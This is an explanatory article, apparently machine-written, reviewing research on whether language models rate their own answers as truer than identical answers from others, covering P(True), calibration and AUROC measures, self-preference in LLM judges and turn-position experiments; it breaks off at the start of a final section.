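# Do language models overrate the truth of their own answers?

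## What does it mean for a model to overrate its own answers?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate an answer, a program repeatedly draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A program can also give the network a finished answer, usually one the same network generated, and ask whether it is correct. Researchers often treat the probability the network then gives to "true" as the model's degree of belief, and developers use such numbers to decide when a system should withhold an answer.

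Suppose a user asks a model who the third president of the United States was, and it replies "James Monroe". (It was Thomas Jefferson.) The user then asks whether that answer is correct, and the model puts a probability of 0.70 on "true". In a new conversation, a user gives the question and the answer "James Monroe" together and asks whether the answer is correct. This time the model puts 0.55 on "true". The two figures are invented, but the gap is realistic. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports an average rise of 15.8 percentage points when an identical answer moves from the user's side of the conversation to the model's.

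The facts of American history are the same in both conversations. If 0.55 is a fair estimate given everything the model has learned, the extra 0.15 is inflation, the part of a truth judgment on the model's own answer that exceeds what the evidence for the answer warrants. (This assumes that having produced an answer is no evidence for it, which is disputable.) A model can also be overconfident about every answer, whoever supplied it. Overrating its own answers is a narrower failing, and distinguishing the two requires some additional tools.

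### Asking a model whether an answer is true

The prompt in the example is a truth query, which shows the model a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), set the pattern for these queries. Its prompt gives the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and ends where the model should fill in the letter. The researchers call the probability the model gives to the "true" option P(True).

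The probability of an answer's words can be a misleading measure of a model's confidence that the answer is true. A model that has learned who the first president was may spread its probability over "Washington", "George Washington" and a dozen longer phrasings, so that no single one looks likely. The probability also depends on the surrounding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the same answers' average probability as 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. P(True) avoids the problem of multiple phrasings because it is the probability of a single token, but it also depends on the wording of the prompt.

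The other two methods are forms of verbalized confidence, in which the model states its confidence in its output. One asks for a percentage. The other offers a list of phrases, and the researchers convert the chosen phrase into a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly between 0 and 1, so that "somewhat high" counts as 0.67. The model never sees these numbers, so the conversion is entirely the researchers' choice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and prints a range beside each phrase, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely".

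Most people use language models in a chat format. Developers train a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow instructions in a conversation. A template divides the input into a user turn, which holds the person's message, and an assistant turn, where the model writes its reply. The network still processes one string of tokens, with markers between the parts. Kadavath and colleagues, who worked mainly with base models, note in a footnote that a language model typically has no explicit way to distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens a third party supplied. The chat markers provide a cue, but anyone who controls the input can make the cue false by writing their own text into the assistant turn.

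### Credence, calibration and discrimination

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. If a model assigns a 75% probability to "True" after the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club", researchers usually infer that it has a credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They can also estimate confidence without asking the model whether a sentence is true. If they ask it 100 times who directed the film and 95 of the replies are "David Fincher", they infer a confidence of about 95%. Keeling and Street (2024), who give both examples in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think that researchers generally mean such statements about credence literally. They doubt that the methods are reliable, even if models do have credences.

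Nobody can check a model's stated probability against its belief directly, so researchers compare it with whether the answer is correct. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is correct, so that about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct. Discrimination is a separate property, which a model can have without being calibrated and can lack even if it is calibrated. It measures how well the probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever their absolute level.

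The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by rating, takes the distance between average rating and share correct in each bin, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the share correct and the mean rating in that bin. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each rating $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

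$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model rates ten of its own answers, five of which are correct, and uses only two ratings:

| P(True) | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. For the Brier score, each of the four correct answers at 0.9 contributes 0.01, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The correct answer at 0.6 contributes 0.16, and each of the four wrong ones contributes 0.36. The total is 2.45, so the average over ten answers is 0.245. This is hardly better than the 0.25 a model would get by assigning 0.5 to every answer.

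The ratings are still useful, since four of the five answers rated 0.9 are right and four of the five rated 0.6 are wrong. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Ratings that carry no information get 0.5, and ratings that put every correct answer above every wrong one get 1. The example has 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer is rated higher in 16, the same in 8 and lower in 1, so the AUROC is 0.80.

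If every 0.9 becomes 0.8 and every 0.6 becomes 0.2, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.16, but the AUROC stays at 0.80 because the order of the answers has not changed. The original ratings were too high at both levels and ranked the answers as well as the corrected ones do. A more extreme model might give 0.99 to all five correct answers and 0.90 to all five wrong ones. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its Brier score would be about 0.41, much worse than if it rated every answer 0.5.

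Real models show a milder version of the same pattern. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, which is respectable, and an average ECE of 0.433, which is very poor.

ECE uses absolute distances, so it doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. When Kim and Kang used the probability of the answers' own tokens as the score in the two settings above, the average ECE was 0.309 in one and 0.308 in the other. But the scores fell below accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set in the first setting, and above it in all 20 in the second. Measuring inflation therefore also requires the signed difference between mean rating and share correct, which is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 in the ten-answer example.

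ECE figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Even within one paper, ECE can vary widely with the method of asking. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.03 by P(True), 0.17 by stated percentage and 0.27 by verbal scale.

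Uniform overconfidence does little harm when the goal is only to rank a model's answers by reliability. But if the model overrates only its own answers, it distorts the ranking when those answers are pooled with answers from other sources. If the model adds 0.15 to the score of every answer it wrote, its own wrong answer that should score 0.60 scores 0.75 and ranks above another source's correct answer at 0.70. An AUROC computed only on the model's own answers would not reveal this problem.

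### Four senses of "own"

"Own" is ambiguous, and the experiments differ in which sense they vary.

In the plainest sense, an answer is a model's own if the model generated it. Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers from a model, then asked the same model whether they were true, without saying who had written them. Kim and Kang tested stated confidence in a similar way. On questions a model had got wrong, they gave it either its own wrong answer or another model's wrong answer, in the same position and with no author named. Confidence was 0.044 higher for the model's own answer. They suggest this may be because the model agrees with what it would say anyway, not because it wrote the answer.

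An answer can also count as the model's own because it appears in the assistant turn, and it need not have come from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues varied whether answers appeared in that turn. They placed each of the four options of a multiple-choice question there, one at a time, so the model had not picked three of every four "own" answers.

A prompt can also state, truly or falsely, who produced an answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story constraints from a fixed list of 200, then score the selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models wrote no prose, so there was no style to recognize. Selections scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when described as "your own selection" than when described as the work of "another language model",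 regardless of who had made them. The scores measure quality in a task with no correct answers, so the difference can't be converted into a shift in P(True). The label can also change along with the turn, as in the stated-percentage prompts of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, where the question refers to "your answer" when the answer is in the assistant turn and to "the answer" when it is in the user turn.

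Last, a text can be the model's own in the sense that it reads like something the model would write. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that scored texts with no indication of who wrote them. Scores depended on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a given model. Models tend to assign low perplexity to their own output, which alone could make them prefer it. If so, someone else's text with equally low perplexity would get the same advantage.

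If a model becomes more confident in an answer when the answer is moved into the assistant turn, that is only weak evidence about whether it would favour its own answer in an unlabelled pair. And if it shows no preference in an unlabelled pair, labels could still bias its judgement.

### Why a raw gap does not prove bias

A model can rate its own answers above another model's without overrating them. Suppose it gives its own answers an average P(True) of 0.8 and a weaker model's answers 0.5. If 80% of its answers and 50% of the weaker model's are right, both averages are accurate. This problem came up early in research on models as judges, where one model scores or compares the outputs of others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) therefore defines self-preference as rating one's own text above others' when human annotators find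 the quality equal. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates harmful self-preference from legitimate preference for an answer that is better.

The story-constraint experiment shows how misleading the raw figure can be. Before any labels were introduced, the model Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and everyone else's 3.79, the largest gap of the ten judges. This gap is not good evidence of self-favoritism, because nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for how harshly each judge scored and how good each selector was. After they also excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same couple of scores, the average advantage for a judge's own work was 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero. The same judges later showed the label effect described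 above.

Question difficulty is another confound, even when answers are checked against a key. A model that got a question wrong may also be poor at judging answers to it, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer over a correct one almost by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore count as bias only how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than to favour a similarly inferior one from another model. If a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one 40% of the time and another model's equally wrong answer 35% of the time (again, invented figures), the bias is 5 percentage points.

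Changing only the attribution of a text avoids both confounds, since its quality and difficulty stay the same. But this method can vary only the turn the text appears in or the label it carries, not whether the model generated it. To test whether a model overrates answers because it generated them, researchers have to compare different texts and match them for correctness as well as they can.

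## How well do models judge answers they sampled themselves?

Kadavath and colleagues first tested models on answers that people had written. They turned multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, into pairs of truth queries, one with the correct option and one with a random wrong option. They gave these queries to four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest model was well calibrated on this test, except that its ratings near 0 and 1 were too extreme.

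Next, the researchers had the models answer questions themselves, then used the same kind of query on each answer. Some were short, such as answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, missing words in passages from Lambada, and answers to arithmetic problems. Others were long, such as written solutions to school maths problems from GSM8k and Python functions for the programming tasks in Codex HumanEval. The researchers sampled the answers at temperature 1, meaning they drew each token with the probability the model gave it.

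Calibration was much worse on these answers. When the prompt held no examples from the task, P(True) was close to 50% for a typical sample. A rating near 50% is too high for a model that is usually wrong and too low for one that is usually right, so this doesn't necessarily mean the model overrates its answers. The 52B model rated almost all of its arithmetic answers above 50%, but its ratings were still generally noticeably higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

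Putting 20 examples from the same task in the prompt, each with a question, a proposed answer and whether the answer was correct, fixed much of this. The examples mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC. This is probably because a model can estimate from 20 marked answers roughly how often answers to this kind of question are right, which is enough to shift all its ratings up or down but not to tell one answer from another. The examples came from the test set itself. A developer with no marked answers for a task would be left with the poorly calibrated ratings.

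Kadavath and colleagues also sampled five answers to a question from the model, listed them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model to judge one of them. One example in their fixed prompt lists five different products for 33 × 849, and the answer being judged is wrong. In another, three of the five ideas for 33 + 4 are 37, which is right. A model can learn from such examples that an answer is more likely to be right when the samples agree. The extra samples improved ratings significantly on short answers but less on maths solutions and code, perhaps because two long solutions are rarely identical even when both are right.

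The models achieved their best Brier scores when given both the 20 examples and the extra samples. Answers that the 52B model rated above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Self-evaluation also improved with model size, even though larger models make subtler mistakes. Some of the small models' scores are less impressive than they look, because the smallest models got nearly every GSM8k and HumanEval problem wrong and could get an excellent Brier score by rating every answer near zero.

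### Why a model's own answers are hard to judge

Kadavath and colleagues give two possible explanations for the poorer ratings. A model's samples may lie close to its own decision boundary, the line between what it would accept and reject, or the model may be overconfident about its own samples.

The first explanation doesn't require models to be biased toward their own answers. One sample question is who the first president of the United States was, with Michael Jackson as an option. Almost any model can reject that. But a model only samples answers it gives a fair amount of probability, so the absurd ones are mostly gone before it is asked whether an answer is true. The remaining answers are a mixture of correct ones and errors that look plausible to that model.

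An experiment in the paper's appendix gives some support to this. Models of each size rated answers sampled from models of every size, and all of them found smaller models' answers easier to sort into right and wrong. The 52B model found the 800M model's answers easier to sort than its own, but the 800M model also found its own answers easier to sort than the 52B model's. If models found answers hard to judge because they had written them, the 800M model should have had the most trouble with its own. The difficulty seems to come mostly from how good the wrong answers are.

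The cross-evaluation doesn't rule out overconfidence, because it used AUROC, which would stay the same if every model added 0.1 to the ratings of its own answers. The prompts called each answer a "proposed answer" and didn't state who had written it, so any overrating must have come from the content of the answers and not from a label.

### How selection can inflate ratings

A model can overrate its own answers even without any information about who wrote them. Suppose a question has several right answers, and a model considers two candidates, each with a 0.4 chance of being correct. The model's estimate for each candidate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, independently of its estimate for the other and of whether either candidate is correct. These estimates average 0.4, so they are right on average. But if the model gives whichever answer has the higher estimate, its estimate for that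 answer averages 0.5, while the answer's chance of being correct is still 0.4.

There is a 3/4 chance that at least one candidate gets 0.6, and a 1/4 chance that both get 0.2. The average rating of the answer it gives is therefore

$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.5.$$

The model rates these answers 0.5 on average, but only 40% of them are correct. A second judge, whose estimates have the same spread but independent errors, rates them 0.4 on average, because its errors did not affect which answers the model gave. The model overrates them by 0.1 even though it has no preference for its own answers. With five candidates, its average rating would rise to about 0.59.

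Decision analysts know this as the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes an analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's simulated figures, but the disappointment still shrank as the true values moved further apart. The same should hold for answers, because when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, errors in the estimates rarely change which one the model gives.

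A fully calibrated judge would not have this problem, because calibration requires the ratings to be right at every level, not just on average. If the model in the example were calibrated, 60% of the candidates it rated 0.6 would be correct, as would 20% of those it rated 0.2. Choosing the higher-rated candidate would then select better answers, and half of the answers it gave would be correct, matching their average rating of 0.5. Strictly, the ratings have to be calibrated given both estimates, since the model uses both to choose. The table adds an intermediate case.

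| | Ratings are pure noise | Ratings are partly informative | Ratings are calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among candidates rated 0.6 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Correct among candidates rated 0.2 | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Model's average rating of the answers it gives | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of those answers that are correct | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Second judge's average rating | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

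The two judges' ratings differ by 0.10 in every column. In the first column the model's ratings are too high, and in the last the second judge's are too low. A researcher can't tell these cases apart by comparing a model's ratings with an outside judge's, and also has to check whether the answers are true.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". This means moving each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and moving it further when the estimate is less reliable. The estimates in the first column carry no information, so both should become 0.4. In the middle column, 0.6 should become 0.5 and 0.2 should become 0.3. The 20 marked examples in the experiments of Kadavath and colleagues may have worked partly by supplying the expected value toward which the ratings should move.

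Language models don't usually write out two candidates and pick the one they rate higher. At temperature 1 they draw answers at random, with likelier answers coming up more often. If the model in the example chose between its candidates in proportion to its estimates, its average rating would be 0.45 instead of 0.5, so half the inflation would remain. The example also makes a larger assumption, that the same errors affect both the choice and the rating. This is plausible because a network's parameters don't change between answering and checking. If training has linked "third president" too strongly to "Monroe", that link affects both steps. How much of the error is shared has to be measured. Selection can't explain any rise in confidence that researchers find when they move an identical answer from the user's turn to the model's, because the answer is the same.

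Selection also can't inflate a rating that a model gives before it has an answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict, from the question alone, how likely they were to answer it correctly. The training target was the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. The larger models were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. Models trained only on trivia mostly underestimated their chances on other kinds of task.

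These predictions mostly reflected how hard a question was for models in general, and only slightly what the particular model knew. The researchers compared two 12B models with different training data, using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's predictions were about 6 points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other model got right.

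### Chat models and table questions

Chat models are often trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which raises the probability of responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues warned that this would make them less well calibrated than base models, because it tends to concentrate probability on the responses that earned the most reward. In a quick test on one of their own chat models, they found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three sets of questions. For a choice between two options, that adjustment turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.86. It never changes the order of P(True) ratings, so it can't help a model whose ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

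Some newer models have exactly that problem on questions about tables. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, had chat models answer 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, then asked each one in a separate turn, "Is your answer correct?" For three models he compared this P(True) with a percentage that the model stated along with its answer:

| Model | Correct, P(True) run | Average P(True) | AUROC of P(True) | Correct, stated-confidence run | Average stated confidence | AUROC of stated confidence |
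|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 65.5% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.8% | 0.58 | 0.61 | 65.6% | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.6% | 0.61 | 0.57 | 69.0% | 0.99 | 0.52 |

P(True) was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It was 9 to 23 points too low on average, while stated confidence was 23 to 30 points too high, so the two methods lead to opposite conclusions about whether these models overrate their own answers.

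Gemini's stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better than anything else in the table. Voss suggests that Gemini's training left it with a different spread of first-pass confidence, and that the second question may interfere with the first judgment. The other models gave nearly the same confidence for every answer, so it was little use for ranking them. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5%, but 76.2% of its answers were correct, and its AUROC was 0.52. The comparison between the two methods is imperfect because each used separately generated answers, and Gemini's accuracy was 9 points higher in the P(True) run.

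On TableBench, a much harder set of 836 table questions, the results were less uniform. The AUROC of P(True) was 0.42 for Gemini, which means it tended to rate its wrong answers above its correct ones, and between 0.62 and 0.77 for the other four models. GPT-4o's was the highest, and it was also higher than the AUROC of its stated confidence. GPT-4o-mini's P(True) was too low on average on the easier tables but too high on TableBench. The model got 26.7% of the TableBench questions right, and its P(True) had a calibration error of 0.633. Ratings that are too low can contribute at most 0.267 to that error, so the rest must come from ratings that were too high. Its P(True) appears to change too little with the difficulty of the questions, which makes it too low on easy sets and too high on hard ones.

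Voss drew five answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the confidence score, instead of asking the model for a judgment. On TableBench, this gave Llama an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.62 for P(True). But a model that makes the same mistake five times still gets the highest confidence score. Voss also cautions that later models may be calibrated differently.

### Small models and the choice among samples

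Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, are more optimistic. They tested five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on general knowledge, academic subjects and medical entrance exams. For P(True), each model wrote one answer, always choosing the most likely next token, and then judged it. GPT-4.1 was far more accurate than Ministral, but Ministral's ratings better separated right answers from wrong ones on two of the three question sets. On the academic questions, Ministral's AUROC was 0.67 and GPT-4.1's was 0.62.

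The conclusion that small models assess themselves about as reliably as large ones is fair for ranking, but "reliably" overstates how well they did. Across all models and question sets, the AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.73. The researchers call their measure calibration-AUC, but it is an ordinary AUROC, which measures only ranking, so their results are compatible with any amount of uniform overconfidence.

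They also seem to conflict with the earlier finding that self-evaluation improves with size. The models of Kadavath and colleagues came from one family, while these five come from different developers and had different training, which could easily outweigh an effect of size. Another possible explanation comes from the cross-evaluation experiment, where larger models were better judges but also wrote answers that were harder to judge. Both effects apply when a model assesses itself, and the better judgment need not always outweigh the added difficulty.

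GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was at chance on all three sets, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.51. Oddly, the average token probability of its answers gave AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74, so the model had some information that the truth query did not capture. The same model also graded every answer in the study, including its own, against a reference. The reference should limit any favouritism, but independent grading would have been better.

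One of their other methods is almost exactly the selection example. A model samples four answers, rates each one separately, gives the answer with the highest rating and keeps that rating as its confidence. For "What U.S. state produces the most peaches?", GPT-4.1 rated three answers naming California, the correct state, at 0.98 or 0.99 and one naming Georgia at 0.42. The ratings are clearly informative here, so choosing the highest helps, but any noise in them will push the winning rating up. On the general-knowledge questions, this method raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 65.0% with a single answer to 72.0%, but lowered its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.65. A simple explanation would be that nearly every winning answer has a rating close to 1, which makes it harder to separate correct answers from wrong ones by their ratings.

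Kapikiran and colleagues also tested whether a model rates one of its samples better when it can see the others. Seeing them raised AUROC in 7 of 15 combinations of model and question set and lowered it in the other 8. The benefit that Kadavath and colleagues found with base models and short answers does not seem to carry over reliably.

### When the choice is between two of the model's own answers

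*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most negative result. The researchers had 13 models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each write two different solutions to a problem, choose the better one and state a confidence from 0 to 100. They counted a choice as correct if a majority of three other language models preferred the same solution. Across 17,420 choices in mathematics, factual questions and common sense, average confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct choices than for incorrect ones. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and question set, confidence was higher for the incorrect choices.

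Woo and colleagues' calibration figures also show how an average can mislead. JiuZhang3.0, a 7B mathematics model, had the lowest ECE of the six models they compared, at 0.199. About 54% of its ratings were near 0.50, and 49% of those choices were correct. Another 44% of its ratings were around 0.985, but only 58% of those choices were correct, so a system that acted only when the model was confident would be wrong about four times in ten. The average error is comparatively low because the well-calibrated ratings near 0.50 dilute the large error in the confident group. Woo and colleagues instead attribute it to errors that cancel out, but these figures show no cancellation.

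One proposed measure counts only the categories of question in which a model both chooses well and has a small gap between confidence and accuracy, over a range of thresholds. JiuZhang3.0 scores 0.019 on this measure, while Qwen2.5-32B scores 0.209 despite a worse expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.260. This ranking is probably more useful than the one by ECE for deciding when a system should act on its own, though 0.209 is still a weak result.

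### Why the results disagree

These studies gave different tasks to their models and defined a correct answer differently:

| Study | What the model judged | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Its own sampled answer, with up to 20 marked examples | Reference answers or program tests | Useful ranking; good calibration with examples |
| Voss | Its own answer to a table question | Match with a reference answer | P(True) AUROC 0.42 to 0.77 |
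| Kapikiran and colleagues | Its own likeliest answer | GPT-OSS-120B's comparison with a reference | P(True) AUROC 0.50 to 0.73 |
| Woo and colleagues | Its choice between two of its own solutions | Majority vote of three language models | Confidence gap of 0.005 |

The most important difference is probably whether the model could benefit from knowing which questions are hard. In the first three studies, the answers being ranked belonged to many different questions. A model that rated answers to easy questions higher would do better than chance, even if it couldn't tell which of two answers to the same question was right. Woo and colleagues removed most of that advantage by asking for a choice within each question. Both solutions also came from the same model, so they would often contain the same mistake. If both were right or both wrong, the three voters had to choose for some reason other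 than correctness. All three agreed in only 53% to 75% of cases. Restricting the analysis to those cases raised the confidence gap from 0.005 to just 0.008, so noisy voting can't be the whole explanation.

The wording of the query also matters. Kapikiran et al. asked whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", which a true but unhelpful answer would fail, but graded the answer only on whether it matched the reference. That mismatch should lower AUROC even for a model with perfect judgment. Voss asked about "your answer", which tells the model the answer is its own, while Kadavath et al. and Kapikiran et al. asked about a "proposed answer". These studies also used different models and questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that cue.

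Finally, some answers are harder to check than others. Deciding whether "Thomas Jefferson" is right takes recall, whereas checking a total from a table means finding the right rows and adding them again. P(True) is the probability of a single token, so a model that has to give it immediately can't redo the sum first. This may be why P(True) did worst on Voss's tables, but his experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

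## Is the same answer rated truer when it is shown as the model's own?

The most direct test of inflation has a model rate the same answer twice, once shown as its own and once as someone else's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran this test on six open-weight models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). Their main dataset was MMLU, which has four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. For each option of each question, they wrote two prompts. In one, the user asks the question, the assistant turn gives the option as the answer, and the user then asks how confident the model is. In the other, a single user message contains the question, the answer and the request for confidence. They measured confidence with P(True), a stated percentage and the seven-phrase verbal scale.

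They then ran similar comparisons on GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and MMLU questions without the list of options, and also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose parameters aren't public. The table shows how much higher confidence and calibration error (ECE) were in the assistant turn than in the user turn, in percentage points. Every row except the last is an average over the six open models.

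| Questions | Confidence: P(True) | Confidence: percentage | Confidence: verbal scale | ECE: P(True) | ECE: percentage | ECE: verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 26.1 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| MMLU, no options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 6.3 | 14.8 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

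On four-option MMLU, confidence was higher in the assistant turn for every model and every method, and all 18 differences were statistically significant, though their size varied widely. Qwen3 30B's confidence rose by 7 points on P(True) and 46 on the verbal scale, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose by 11 points on P(True) and 2.5 on the verbal scale. It is hard to say which of these two models favours its own answers more, because the two measures rank them differently.

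Overconfidence can also be checked without an answer key, because exactly one of the four options is correct and a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Averaged over the models, the totals ranged from about 198% to 315% in the assistant turn and from 135% to 243% in the user turn, depending on the method. The lowest totals must belong to P(True), because its rise of 15.8 points per option adds up to the 63-point difference between 135% and 198%. The models rated each option in a separate conversation, so nothing forced the ratings to add up to 100%. But the user-turn totals are still well above 100%, so moving an answer out of the assistant turn removes only part of the overconfidence.

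### Why this isn't sycophancy

The same answer got a higher rating in the assistant turn than in the user's message. If the main influence on these ratings were sycophancy, chat models' tendency to agree with views that users express, even wrong ones, the user's version should have been rated higher, because rejecting it would mean contradicting the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model "implicitly trusts its own generation process", as if it would have given a different answer had it not been confident. That inference would be a mistake on four-option MMLU, because the researchers had inserted the answers.

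The experiment is a weak test of sycophancy, though, because the user never claims that the answer is right. The user presents "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" and asks how confident the model is, which someone who doubts the answer could just as easily do.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the effect of a user's attitude from the effect of any answer the user supplies. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and then received a follow-up message. P(True) barely changed when the user asked it to answer again, whether or not the user first said "Yes, that's correct." When the user instead proposed a wrong answer, P(True) fell by 0.26 on average, and by 0.85 in cases where the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. A user's approval therefore adds almost nothing to P(True) for this model, so there may be little sycophancy of that kind for an ownership effect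 to overcome.

When the model is asked to answer again, its own turns contain two answers, usually the same one both times. If showing an answer in the model's turn raised P(True), showing it there a second time doesn't seem to have raised it much further. Tran tested one small model on one set of questions and didn't compare the assistant turn with the user turn.

### What else changes between the two prompts

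Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their prompts differ only in the position of the answer, but their prompts for the percentage and the verbal scale also switch between "your answer" and "the answer", and only the assistant-turn version begins by telling the model to answer the question. The measured rise therefore combines the effect of the position with the effect of telling the model whose answer it is. This doesn't matter much to a developer who wants to know what happens in ordinary use, where the two go together, but it makes it harder to explain why the ratings rise.

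The assistant-turn prompt is also a short conversation, while the user-turn prompt is a single message. This difference alone can shift confidence. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compared models that received clues over several messages with models that read a summary of the same clues in one message. Accuracy hardly differed. But on one of the tasks, the average P(True) of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81% in the conversation to 52% with the summary, and its stated confidence fell from 87% to 73%. On MMLU, the same model's P(True) differed by 13 points between the assistant-turn and user-turn prompts. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because a summary rewrites the clues as well as merging the messages, but the format could explain some of that gap.

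Format doesn't always shift confidence in that direction. Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence rose from 81% to 88% when it read the summary. Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as a conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed the same, which would lower its rating of an answer in a longer conversation. A better control would keep the number of messages fixed. The user could give the question and the answer in one message, the assistant could reply "OK", and the user could then ask about the answer.

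The experiment also lacks a neutral baseline, so it can't show whether the assistant turn raises confidence or the user turn lowers it. The paper's full results offer a hint, because the researchers also asked the instruction-tuned models for their confidence in plain text, without the chat template. Averaged over the six models, the ECE of P(True) was 0.272 in plain text, 0.288 with the answer in the assistant turn and 0.190 with the answer in the user turn. If the assistant turn raised an otherwise neutral rating, the plain-text figure should be close to the user-turn figure. It is much closer to the assistant-turn figure, and the same is true for the percentage and verbal scales. Perhaps the models treat plain text much as they treat their own replies, or perhaps they are unusually skeptical of answers that a user asks them to check.

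### Answers the model would not have given

Inserting all four MMLU options as the model's "own" answers helps isolate the effect of position, but it may exaggerate how much models overrate the answers they really give.

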